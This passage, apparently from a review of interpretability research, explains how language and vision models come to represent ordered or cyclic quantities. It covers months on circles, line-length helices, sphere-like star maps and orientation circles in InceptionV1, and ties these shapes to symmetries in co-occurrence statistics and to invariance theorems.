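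The geometry extends only partly to other ordered quantities. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. For bracket depth and table columns, a single component captured over 90 percent of the variance between averages. They count this as a replication of the curve, but it suggests a much straighter arrangement than Haiku's. They found no clear order for the size of numbers. Their interventions tested what a probe could read but did not test the effect on the model's output.

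Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), two of whom worked on the Haiku study, found a closer match in a much larger open model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, they asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 became active at different stages as a sentence approached its target length.

When the model reads several random strings of equal length, the same heads have matching curves for the current position and the target length, and the curves also show ringing. In a separate test, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the representations at the ends of two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then usually predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. This shows where the model stores the target length, but it doesn't test the curve itself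 because they replaced whole representations.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the shape more directly in Llama 3.1 8B. They found a helix at layer 5. Removing its three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model, training one on the correct newlines as usual. For the other, they only pushed the layer-5 representations towards an ideal helix, without training on the model's output.

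| Version of the model | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on correct newlines | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix alone cut the error by almost half, and with five or more earlier lines as examples, that version's error was within 0.4 characters of the error of the version trained on newlines. This is good evidence that the shape is connected to the task. But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained version into the unaltered model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit must have come from other changes made in training. The version with the lowest error also had a helix only slightly neater than the original, so how closely a model's counts follow an ideal helix poorly predicts how well it breaks lines.

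## Why text statistics produce circles and curves

GPT-2 places the months around a circle although it can't do calendar arithmetic, so the arithmetic can't be the reason for the circle. Karkada and colleagues trace such shapes to the text itself, proving that word embeddings form circles and curves if the co-occurrence of two words depends only on how far apart their meanings lie in time or space. Their proof is the strongest theoretical reason so far to expect language models to contain shapes like those learned for modular addition.

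### From word counts to coordinates

The account of word analogies used the ratio M(i, j), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance. Karkada and colleagues use a normalized version:

M\*(i, j) = 2(M(i, j) − 1)/(M(i, j) + 1).

This measure is 0 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts. It always lies between −2 and 2, so a few extreme pairs can't dominate the result. For moderate values of M, it is very close to the natural logarithm of M. For example, when M is 1.5, the measure is 0.4 and log M is 0.405.

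An eigenvector of M\* is a list with one number for each word. Multiplying the list by M\* only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each leading eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's embedding. The eigenvectors therefore determine the shape of the embeddings.

For most words, only a computer can find these eigenvectors, but translation symmetry makes it possible to derive them by hand. The months have this symmetry if the entry of M\* for any two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that it is the same for January and February as for November and December.

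### Four seasons

The four seasons are a small enough example to work through in full. Suppose M\* is 1 for a season and itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons, and 0.1 for opposite seasons. The matrix then has these eigenvectors:

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
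| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

We can check the second pattern by multiplying it by winter's row of the matrix, which is 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4. This gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, or 0.9 times winter's original value. The rows for the other seasons give 0, −0.9 and 0, so the whole pattern is multiplied by 0.9.

The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. PCA centres the embeddings by subtracting their average, which removes the constant pattern and leaves the cosine and sine as the first two principal components. After scaling, winter lies at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The seasons lie in order around a circle rather than an oval because the two eigenvalues are equal.

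The alternating pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn. This bends the circle into a saddle-shaped curve, like the edge of a Pringles crisp. Other researchers had already noticed that shape in language models' representations of the months.

The slow waves that form the circle are the leading principal components when co-occurrence declines with distance. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this. If opposite seasons had a co-occurrence of 0.4 and neighbouring seasons only 0.1, the eigenvectors would be the same, but the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the circular pair only 0.6. The first principal component would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

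### Months and years

The same argument works for any number of items spaced evenly around a cycle. Take a wave cos(θx), where x is an item's position. The matrix replaces each item's value with a weighted sum of all the values, and items at distance d on either side have the same weight. Their values add up to

cos(θ(x + d)) + cos(θ(x − d)) = 2cos(θd)cos(θx).

This is the original wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on x. The same holds at every distance, so the matrix changes only the wave's height. It scales sin(θx) by the same factor, which is why the waves come in equal pairs.

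For the 12 months, the slowest pair of waves places each month 30 degrees further around a circle. The next pair advances 60 degrees a month, so it goes around twice a year. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two months in Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. In that case, the radius of the circle for a wave of frequency k is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²k²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls. Faster waves have smaller radii, so a two-dimensional plot shows the once-a-year circle.

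Years don't repeat, so the sequence has two ends. The earliest year has neighbours on only one side, and waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the period no longer solve the problem. Karkada and colleagues solved it for co-occurrence that falls exponentially. The components are still sines and cosines but complete fractional numbers of cycles. For instance, if co-occurrence falls to about 37 percent across half the period, the first three components complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles.

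The slowest component rises over most of the range of years, and the second slowest peaks in the middle and is low at both ends. Together they trace an open loop, with the earliest and latest years at its ends. The faster components add smaller bends, which are the ripples researchers have seen in language models' representations of years.

### Tests on Wikipedia and a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences among the 25,000 most common words in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They estimated how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance, and from that estimate predicted the coordinates of the months and of the years from 1700 to 2020. The predicted shapes closely matched those in embeddings made from the full co-occurrence matrix. The theory also predicts the curve that any two components trace when plotted against each other, and these curves matched too. This is a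 stricter test than finding a circle, because each pair of components has its own predicted curve.

Some words depart from the pattern. "May" is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when calculating the principal components of the months. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years.

The theory usually gets the absolute size of the components wrong. The simplest version of the proof assumes that M\* has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the actual matrix's eigenvalues are negative. The theory still predicted the relative sizes and the frequencies correctly.

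For the Wikipedia comparison, the researchers calculated the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M\* instead of training word2vec. The match therefore shows that real text has nearly the required symmetry, but it doesn't show that training finds these eigenvectors. That claim rests on earlier work.

They then compared the predictions with representations in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, using prompts such as "The month of the year is May". The months formed a circle and the years an open, rippled curve. This matters because Gemma is trained to predict the next token, not to reproduce a table of word counts. But the comparison was largely visual, and Gemma's representations also reflected how it splits text. It reads years one digit at a time, which made its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar.

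### Maps and timelines

The theory also applies to places, which vary in two dimensions. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the Llama 2 models' representations of the names of places and historical figures. The probes explained 88 to 91 percent of the variance in latitude and longitude, and 79 to 84 percent of the variance in year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark described such representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

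Waves make this kind of decoding easy because a linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the components, and a sum of enough sines can approximate a straight line. For positions along one full cycle, the slowest sine explains 61 percent of the variance, the two slowest 76 percent, and the ten slowest 94 percent. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r components the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r in one dimension and 1/√r in two. A map therefore needs many more components than a timeline for the same accuracy. In their embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, the probe's error on its training years fell at the predicted rate.

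The researchers tested the two-dimensional case on the 48 contiguous US states. The states are unevenly spaced, so they assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres and found the eigenvectors by computer. In both the model and the Wikipedia embeddings, the leading components varied slowly across the map. The components of Gemma 2 2B and a separate text-embedding model looked similar. The researchers chose the two settings of their distance formula by eye, and they omitted Gemma's first component because it mainly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

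Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics in 2009, before these models existed. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis of Gurnee and Tegmark with static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. Using the average of the word vectors in each name, the probes explained 50 to 59 percent of the variance in coordinates and 42 to 57 percent of the variance in year of death.

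Some of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names. Barenholtz also tested embeddings with a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so places or people with the same name have different vectors.

| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
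| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

This is good evidence that word associations alone could support much of the decoding. The comparison favors the article vectors, since Llama has to work out which place or person a name refers to, while the vectors come with that information. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the test names. Even so, Llama located places far more precisely.

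Barenholtz then examined how detailed the probes' recovered map was. Predicting the average location of each place's true country would explain 96 to 97 percent of the variance, so a probe can score well just by identifying the country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama, and close to zero with GloVe. Within a century, no probe ordered people well by year of death.

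These findings support the general claim that text statistics contain geographic information, but they fit the distance-based theory less well. Towns in the same country share a language, institutions and currency, so how often their names appear with other words may change abruptly at a border. Under translation symmetry, co-occurrence would depend only on distance, regardless of borders.

When Barenholtz trained probes without one continent and tested them on it, every representation did worse than guessing the average location on that continent. This test doesn't settle whether the representations contain a map, because the theory predicts a curved sheet in representation space, and a linear probe fitted to one part of a curved sheet can easily fail on another.

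### Removing the links between months

The circle does not come only from how often months occur near each other, because it survives when those co-occurrences are removed. Karkada and colleagues' abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they instead edited the Wikipedia matrix, setting M\* to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared near each other only by chance. They then made embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their embeddings closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

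They explain this by the other words in the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year acts as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects how often many words appear. In their model, word i has its own peak season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the time between their peaks. Translation symmetry then follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed.

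The four seasons show why the circle is hard to remove. Suppose each season's name has nine companion words with exactly the same pattern of co-occurrence, such as "snow" and "ski" for winter. The vocabulary now has 40 words, and the eigenvalues are ten times as large, at 19, 9, 9 and 3. Setting the 16 entries among the four season names to zero lowers the two equal eigenvalues only from 9 to about 8.9. In the plane of their eigenvectors, the season names still lie on a circle in the right order, with a radius about 9 percent smaller, because their co-occurrences with the companion words are unchanged.

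Adding more seasonal words would make the effect even smaller, because the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of these words while the number of erased entries stays the same. But the argument that the circle survives holds only if the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words. With as many dimensions as words, they could also reproduce the erased entries.

To test the explanation, Karkada and colleagues made embeddings from only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the co-occurrences between months set to zero. The seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Adding more seasonal words improved the reconstruction faster than adding words chosen at random.

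The test shows that a few seasonal words are enough. The researchers found those words by comparing the vocabulary with the embeddings of the months, so the test doesn't show that someone who didn't know the calendar could discover it this way. Similar redundancy protects the analogy between "king" and "queen" from the same kind of edit.

### Beyond circles

Shifting every month by the same amount is one kind of symmetry. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to symmetries that form other groups, including rotations in three dimensions. They prove that if a group's operations move the words around without changing co-occurrence, the embeddings' coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations. These are the basic families of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's operations combine.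 For the months, the matrices reduce to sines and cosines. Chughtai and colleagues had already found irreducible representations in networks trained to combine group operations.

The theory was tested on months, musical chords, and stars and constellations. The table gives the average cosine between the predicted and measured positions, both with the original labels and after randomly reassigning them. A cosine of 1 is a perfect match.

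| Items | Symmetry | Source of the positions | Match | Match with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Shifts around the year | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 24 chords | Transposition and inversion | 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 24 chords | Transposition and inversion | ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 39 sky objects | Rotations of the sphere | Four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |
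| 188 sky objects | Rotations of the sphere | Mistral Large 2, a language model | 0.92 | 0.12 |

For the months, the two largest eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 instead of equal, so the circle was slightly oval. The researchers kept only the roughly 16 percent of uses of "may" where nearby words suggested the month. Without this filter, the match fell to 0.90.

Transposition moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and inversion mirrors the notes, which swaps major and minor chords. Forcing the co-occurrence matrix to obey both symmetries preserved 82 percent of its variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords preserved as much. In the leading plane, the major chords formed one circle and the minor chords another. Neighbours on each circle, such as C major and G major, were a fifth apart instead of a semitone, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths.

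Symmetry limits the chord embeddings to a small set of possible circles, some of which place chords a semitone apart next to each other. Patterns in the corpus of Bach's music determine which circle is largest. The ChordBERT result is weaker evidence that the circles come from corpus statistics, because the researchers estimated their sizes from the model's own representations instead of from the text it was trained on.

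### A sphere of stars

Berdnikov and Liokumovich found earlier in 2026 that large language models, when prompted about which objects are close together in the sky, represent stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed those representations. Their theory predicts components that follow spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three slowest-varying harmonics are an object's three coordinates on the sphere, and the next five vary twice as fast.

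In Mistral Large 2, the leading components mostly followed the slowest harmonics, and the next components mostly followed the second set. The slowest harmonics form the same sphere that the earlier study found, and the new analysis adds finer structure to it, so Storan and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they argue that the representation is not a sphere. Five of the seven models showed a similar order. The theory doesn't explain one exception, GPT-OSS-120B, in which angular distance in the sky accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in similarity between objects, compared with 49 percent in Mistral Large 2.

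The evidence for a link to text is weaker for the sky than for months or chords. Storan and colleagues started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with closeness in the sky. These four books produced a rough sphere, but selecting them this way made that result more likely. General Wikipedia text had no such correlation, partly because star names such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually refer to something else.

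The researchers estimate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's. A large model could easily have been trained on that much. But models are also trained on tables of stellar coordinates, and nobody has shown which source produces the sphere. The prompts were about nearness in the sky, which may also have brought out a structure that is weaker in other contexts.

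### Symmetry in the task and in the text

Networks trained on modular addition and models trained on text can both learn circles of sines and cosines, but the symmetry behind the circles has a different source in each case. In modular addition, increasing one input by 1 and decreasing the other by 1 leaves the answer unchanged. This holds exactly for every pair of numbers, and a network that hasn't learned it will get unseen problems wrong. In text such as Wikipedia, the symmetry is an undesigned regularity in word counts, where pairs of months the same distance apart in the calendar co-occur roughly equally often. Storan and colleagues draw the same distinction, between models trained on a group operation and models trained on a corpus whose statistics happen to have a symmetry.

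Modular addition and text differ in which circles a model should learn. With a prime modulus such as 113, multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor turns one frequency into another and leaves the addition rule intact. No frequency therefore suits the task better than another, and networks with different starting points learn different ones. In text, the names of months co-occur less often the further apart the months are in the year, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. Two language models trained on similar text should therefore both have the once-a-year circle as their most prominent one. This is a better reason to expect similar shapes across language models than the general hope that networks converge on the same features.

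### Where the theory stops

The proofs concern word embeddings that depend only on pairs of words, but language models also use word order and longer context. In an example Karkada and colleagues give from Gemma, "May" stays out of place through all the layers when the prompt is the month's name alone, but moves towards its position on the circle when it follows "The month of the year is". The theory doesn't describe that movement. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn pairwise correlations before more complex ones, which makes it plausible that pairwise statistics set the initial geometry and later learning modifies it.

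The required symmetry may also be rare. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words don't have it, and they chose their examples because they could demonstrate the symmetry. It is hard to say what operation would move "justice" to "mercy" and leave all other co-occurrences unchanged. Karkada and colleagues also leave hierarchies, such as animals, mammals and dogs, to future work. The proofs don't cover the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track line length either, although it has similar ripples, because documents don't normally state how many characters each line has so far.

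The causal evidence is similarly limited to word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues edited a co-occurrence matrix and recalculated the embeddings. Retraining a language model on altered text would test directly whether the same statistics produce its circles, but they did not do this.

The theory predicts where a model places the months, but not what later layers do with those positions. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, places the months in the predicted circle but adds in base ten.

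## Orientation and other symmetries in vision models

A curve rotated by 360 degrees looks the same as before, so orientation wraps around like the numbers in modular addition. Orientation is therefore a natural place to look for a vision equivalent of the modular-addition circle. Researchers have found such a circle in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, though it is much less clear that training created this circle than that it created the one in arithmetic.

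### Separate detectors for separate angles

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so each layer produces a grid of vectors, one for each position. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues described a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. These orientations span the full 360 degrees because half a turn changes the arc at the top of a circle into the arc at the bottom, while a straight line looks the same after half a turn.

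Cammarata and colleagues tested the neurons on synthetic images of curves and plotted the responses as radial tuning curves, in which the direction from the centre gives the orientation of the curve in the image and the distance gives the strength of the response. A detector for one orientation appears as a narrow petal. The family's petals together covered most of the circle but left gaps at orientations to which no neuron responded strongly.

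*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) filled several of these gaps with sparse autoencoders. Gorton trained them on the network's responses to ImageNet photographs, sampling ten positions from each image and favouring those with strong activity, because backgrounds produce little activity. Some of the features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that no single neuron covered, so combinations of neurons can detect these curves.

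One neuron responded to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve features and one double feature. When Gorton penalized activity more heavily in training, the double feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests the double feature was partly a failure of the autoencoder. Gorton presents the work as an early report with examples but no systematic test.

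Vision transformers, like convolutional networks, can have curve detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports them in the second layer of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Each detector responded to one angle, and together they covered all angles.

### One block for every orientation

A sparse autoencoder tends to split a circle into many single directions, as it does with the weekdays in language models, so one circle can look like several separate detectors. The split loses little accuracy. If eight directions are spaced 45 degrees apart and only one is used at a time, at most 15 percent of a point's squared length goes unexplained, and about 5 percent on average.

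In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) represented each concept with a block of directions instead of a single direction. In the version they used for InceptionV1, the directions within a block are perpendicular to each other. Their block-sparse featurizer projects a representation onto every block, keeps the few longest projections, and adds them up to reconstruct the representation. The length of a projection measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block indicates which variety of the concept is present.

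They first tried the method on artificial data, made by adding points from known shapes such as circles, spheres and rings. On average, their featurizers recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 percent for a standard sparse autoencoder. They built the data to fit the method's assumptions, so this result shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold.

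In InceptionV1, a single block of 16 dimensions stayed active for curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues rotated a synthetic curve through 360 degrees, recorded the block's contribution at each orientation, and split these contributions into harmonics. As the curve turns once, the first harmonic goes around its circle once, the second twice, and so on.

| Harmonic | Repeats every | Share of the block's variance | Share in the network's raw response |
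|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 58.9% | 43.6% |
| 2 | 180° | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 120° | 12.0% | 16.8% |
| 4 | 90° | 7.2% | 7.4% |

The first harmonic is the orientation circle. The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain why the responses of some curve detectors repeat every 180 degrees, a pattern Olah and colleagues noticed in 2020.

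Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so their presence alone means little. To rule out an artefact, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each held only 0.04 percent of the variance. This is convincing evidence that the higher harmonics come from the network's response to curves, not from the featurizer. But random noise is a weak baseline, because it spreads evenly over hundreds of harmonics, while any response that changes smoothly with orientation is concentrated in the first few.

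### Fragments of a circle, or a summary of detectors?

Fel and colleagues argue that the neurons and the autoencoder's features are fragments of a single shape. Describing a layer as a set of separate detectors is closer to describing it as a single shape than this argument suggests. Suppose a layer contains several detectors with the same bell-shaped response, each centred on a different orientation. The share of variance in each harmonic then depends only on the shape of the bell, not on the number of detectors. If the bell has a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the first four harmonics hold 64, 28, 7 and 1 percent of the variance.

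A set of separate detectors therefore automatically produces a circle with higher harmonics. Only an exactly cosine-shaped response would produce the first harmonic alone, so the higher harmonics show that the responses are not exact cosines, which was already visible in the narrow petals.

One way to choose between the descriptions is to compare how many bits each needs to describe a representation to a given accuracy. Fel and colleagues calculated this for DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. Blocks, usually of two to four dimensions, needed fewer bits than single directions. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. These results favour blocks as a general tool, but they come from DINOv3, not from the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

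The harmonics also differ from those in networks trained on modular addition, which have a few scattered frequencies. In InceptionV1 the slowest harmonic is the strongest and the others decline steadily, as they do for the months in text.

### Why invariance leads to waves

Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Harmonics of Learning* that if a group of transformations leaves a network's output unchanged, then under certain conditions the network's weights must follow the group's Fourier components. They offer this as a common explanation for wave-like filters in image networks and for the Fourier features that Nanda and colleagues found in a network trained on modular addition.

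The simplest case is a ring of d pixels. A unit multiplies the value of each pixel h by a complex weight w(h), adds the results, and outputs the magnitude of the sum. The complex weights are equivalent to two real filters, one for the real parts and one for the imaginary parts. Suppose the output stays the same whenever the image shifts one pixel around the ring.

1. Moving the picture one way has the same effect as moving the weights the other way, so the moved weights compute the same function as the original ones.
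2. The theorem assumes that two sets of weights with the same overall size compute the same function only if they differ by a constant factor u of size 1. Each weight is therefore u times the one before it.
3. After d pixels the weights return to the start, so uᵈ = 1.

This leaves only

w(h) = w(0)e^(2πikh/d),

where k is a whole number. The real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine that complete k cycles around the ring.

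With four pixels and k = 1, the two filters are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). For the picture (3, 1, 0, 0), their outputs are 3 and 1, and the squares add up to 10. If the picture moves one pixel to (0, 3, 1, 0), both outputs change, to −1 and 3, but the squares still add up to 10.

We can apply the same reasoning to modular addition by treating the two inputs as rings, one lit at position a and the other at position b. Turning the rings by the same amount in opposite directions leaves a + b unchanged. The weights are then e^(iwa) and e^(−iwb), where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. The squared magnitude of their sum is 2 + 2cos(w(a + b)), which depends only on a + b.

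A rotating picture consists of many rings of pixels around a common centre, each with its own waves. Marchetti and colleagues show filters that look like these wave patterns, taken from an earlier network trained to ignore rotation. Their theorem also covers groups in which the order of operations matters. For those groups, the waves are replaced by matrices like those that Chughtai and colleagues found in networks trained on group operations.

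### Where ordinary image networks depart from the theorem

The derivation gives every weight on the ring the same size, so the filter has to cover the whole ring. Filters in the early layers of image networks are typically Gabor filters, which are waves that fade out within a small patch. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain such local filters, but they suspect that a looser kind of symmetry, defined only locally, might explain them.

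Ordinary classifiers are also only roughly invariant. Tilting a picture of a dog by ten degrees doesn't change its label, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the weights of even an almost invariant network reveal the group's multiplication table, which lists the result of combining any two operations. But for 36 rotations in steps of ten degrees, their guarantee covers a mismatch of only about 0.10 in weight vectors of length 6, even when the weights are perfectly perpendicular.

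The method was more robust in their experiments. They usually recovered the correct table from networks trained on groups of six or eight operations, even after adding noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5 to the training data. But the training objective explicitly rewarded invariance and perpendicular weights, whereas an ordinary classifier is trained only to name the object correctly.

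The theorem also assumes complex weights, which are rare in practice, and in a deep network it applies only to the first layer. It therefore doesn't cover the curve detectors that Gorton studied, which are in the last of InceptionV1's five early layers. The theorem makes it less surprising that networks trained on images and on modular addition both learn Fourier features, but it doesn't predict the circle in InceptionV1.

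### A circle that may already be in the pixels

Training must have created the circle in modular addition, because the tokens start out unrelated. But two curves whose orientations differ by a few degrees already share most of their pixels in the input images.

A ring of eight pixels with three neighbouring pixels lit is a crude picture of a curve. It shares two lit pixels with a copy rotated by one step, one with a copy rotated by two steps, and none with copies rotated further. The overlap between two copies depends only on the angle between them, which is the same kind of symmetry that produces circles from co-occurrence in text. PCA on the eight rotated pictures therefore gives sines and cosines. The first harmonic explains 78 percent of the variance, and the next three explain 13, 2 and 7 percent.

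This example has a clear orientation circle, with weaker higher harmonics, and involves no network. An untrained network would probably preserve much of this circle, because random filters tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A circle in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training organized the orientations.

The noise test by Fel and colleagues doesn't address this possibility, because it starts from the response of the trained network. A more informative control would apply the same stimuli and analysis to the raw pixels and to InceptionV1 before training. The circle's presence is well supported, but no explanation of its origin is yet. The same concern came up with grokking on MNIST, where Liu and colleagues concluded that the raw pixels are already close to an optimal representation.

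Training could still have contributed a good deal to the circle. A large curve and a small one at the same orientation may share few pixels. If the network puts both at the same point on the circle, it must have separated orientation from size, which are mixed together in the pixels. Researchers can test for this by varying everything except orientation and checking whether the circle stays the same.

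Fel and colleagues ran a test of this kind for lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. One block in DINOv3 tracked the amount of light on the object and another tracked the amount of shadow, whichever object was shown. This is good evidence that the blocks separate lighting from the object. However, overall brightness is easy to calculate from pixel values, so a similar result for orientation would show more.

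### Concepts without an obvious symmetry

Rabbits and foxes, like "justice" and "mercy", aren't related by any obvious symmetry, so a theory based on symmetry doesn't predict where a model places them. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied such concepts in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions, at most eight of which could be active for each token.

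Many of the model's concept directions formed clusters, and some pairs pointed in almost opposite ways, such as those for white and black shirts or for vertical and horizontal lines. If the model had packed in as many independent concepts as possible, their directions would have been nearly perpendicular. Fel and colleagues interpret each opposite pair as the two ends of one axis. The pair for lines would also fit a circle, because a line's orientation repeats every 180 degrees, which would put vertical and horizontal on opposite sides. The positions of diagonal lines could distinguish the two explanations.

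How often two concepts were active together was also only weakly correlated (0.28) with how similar their directions were. This seems to contrast with text, where co-occurrence predicts the arrangement of the months, but the two results aren't directly comparable. An autoencoder limited to eight directions per patch gains little from using two that are nearly parallel, so similar concepts may seldom be active together.

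The representation of position within the image did have a simple shape. A linear probe could recover a patch's exact location up to about layer 8. By the final layers, the information about position had shrunk to a two-dimensional sheet, which is consistent with position having two ordered dimensions that don't wrap around.

For concepts in general, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It describes a concept as a region bounded by archetypes, which are landmark points in representation space. The archetypes come in groups, such as animals, colours and textures. Each token's representation is the sum of a few points, each a weighted average of the archetypes in a different group. The representation of a patch of rabbit fur might be the sum of a point near "rabbit" among the animals, one near "brown" among the colours and one near "fluffy" among the textures.

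With two archetypes in each of two groups, the possible sums fill a parallelogram. Its corners are arranged like "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", with one group for royalty and one for gender. More archetypes give solids with more corners.

Under the hypothesis, the average of any two points in one of these regions is still in the region, so it should represent a sensible intermediate. This doesn't hold for a circle, because the average of two opposite points is the centre, which corresponds to no orientation.

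Fel and colleagues argue that attention naturally produces this geometry, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. This is a good reason to take the idea seriously, but it applies equally to language models, where researchers have found circles. The vectors a head averages also change from image to image, whereas the hypothesis requires archetypes that many images share.

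In one test, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. The method largely guarantees this outcome, because those paths pass through real tokens. In another test, weighted averages of only ten archetypes per image reconstructed that image's tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder did. This supports the averaging idea more strongly, though archetypes fitted to one image may not be shared with others. Fel and colleagues call their results "compatible evidence, not proof".

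### Interventions in vision models

We don't yet know whether InceptionV1 uses its orientation circle. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues describe their analysis of InceptionV1 and DINOv3 as "purely statistical". They did intervene in SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the block for pretzels at a chosen value during four steps of generation, and the kind of pretzel changed with the value. They then generated grids of images for hats, men and coffee by varying the values of the corresponding blocks, and nearby values gave similar images.

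These interventions show that the blocks affect what SDXL draws, but the only evidence is example images, with no measured comparison to other steering methods. They also involve objects in a different kind of network, so they are not evidence about the orientation circle.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* comes closer to testing how a classifier uses its features. It identifies small sets of features behind the model's prediction for an image and checks them by switching features off. The selected features accounted for 94 percent of the class score in a standard vision transformer and 85 percent in DINOv2, averaged over sets of different sizes. This is causal evidence that such features matter for classification, but a network could rely on individual curve detectors without using their circular arrangement.

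Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, trained linear probes on representations from DINOv2 and two other models to estimate how far away each part of a scene was. They then kept only the directions in the representation that mattered most to the probe. With DINOv2's full representation, estimates were within about 25 percent of the true distance for 92 percent of pixels, and several dozen directions gave nearly the same result. With random directions, or with only the discarded ones, that share fell below 18 percent. The altered representations were passed only to the probe and not through the rest of the network, so the experiment shows which directions the probe needs but cannot establish whether the network uses them.
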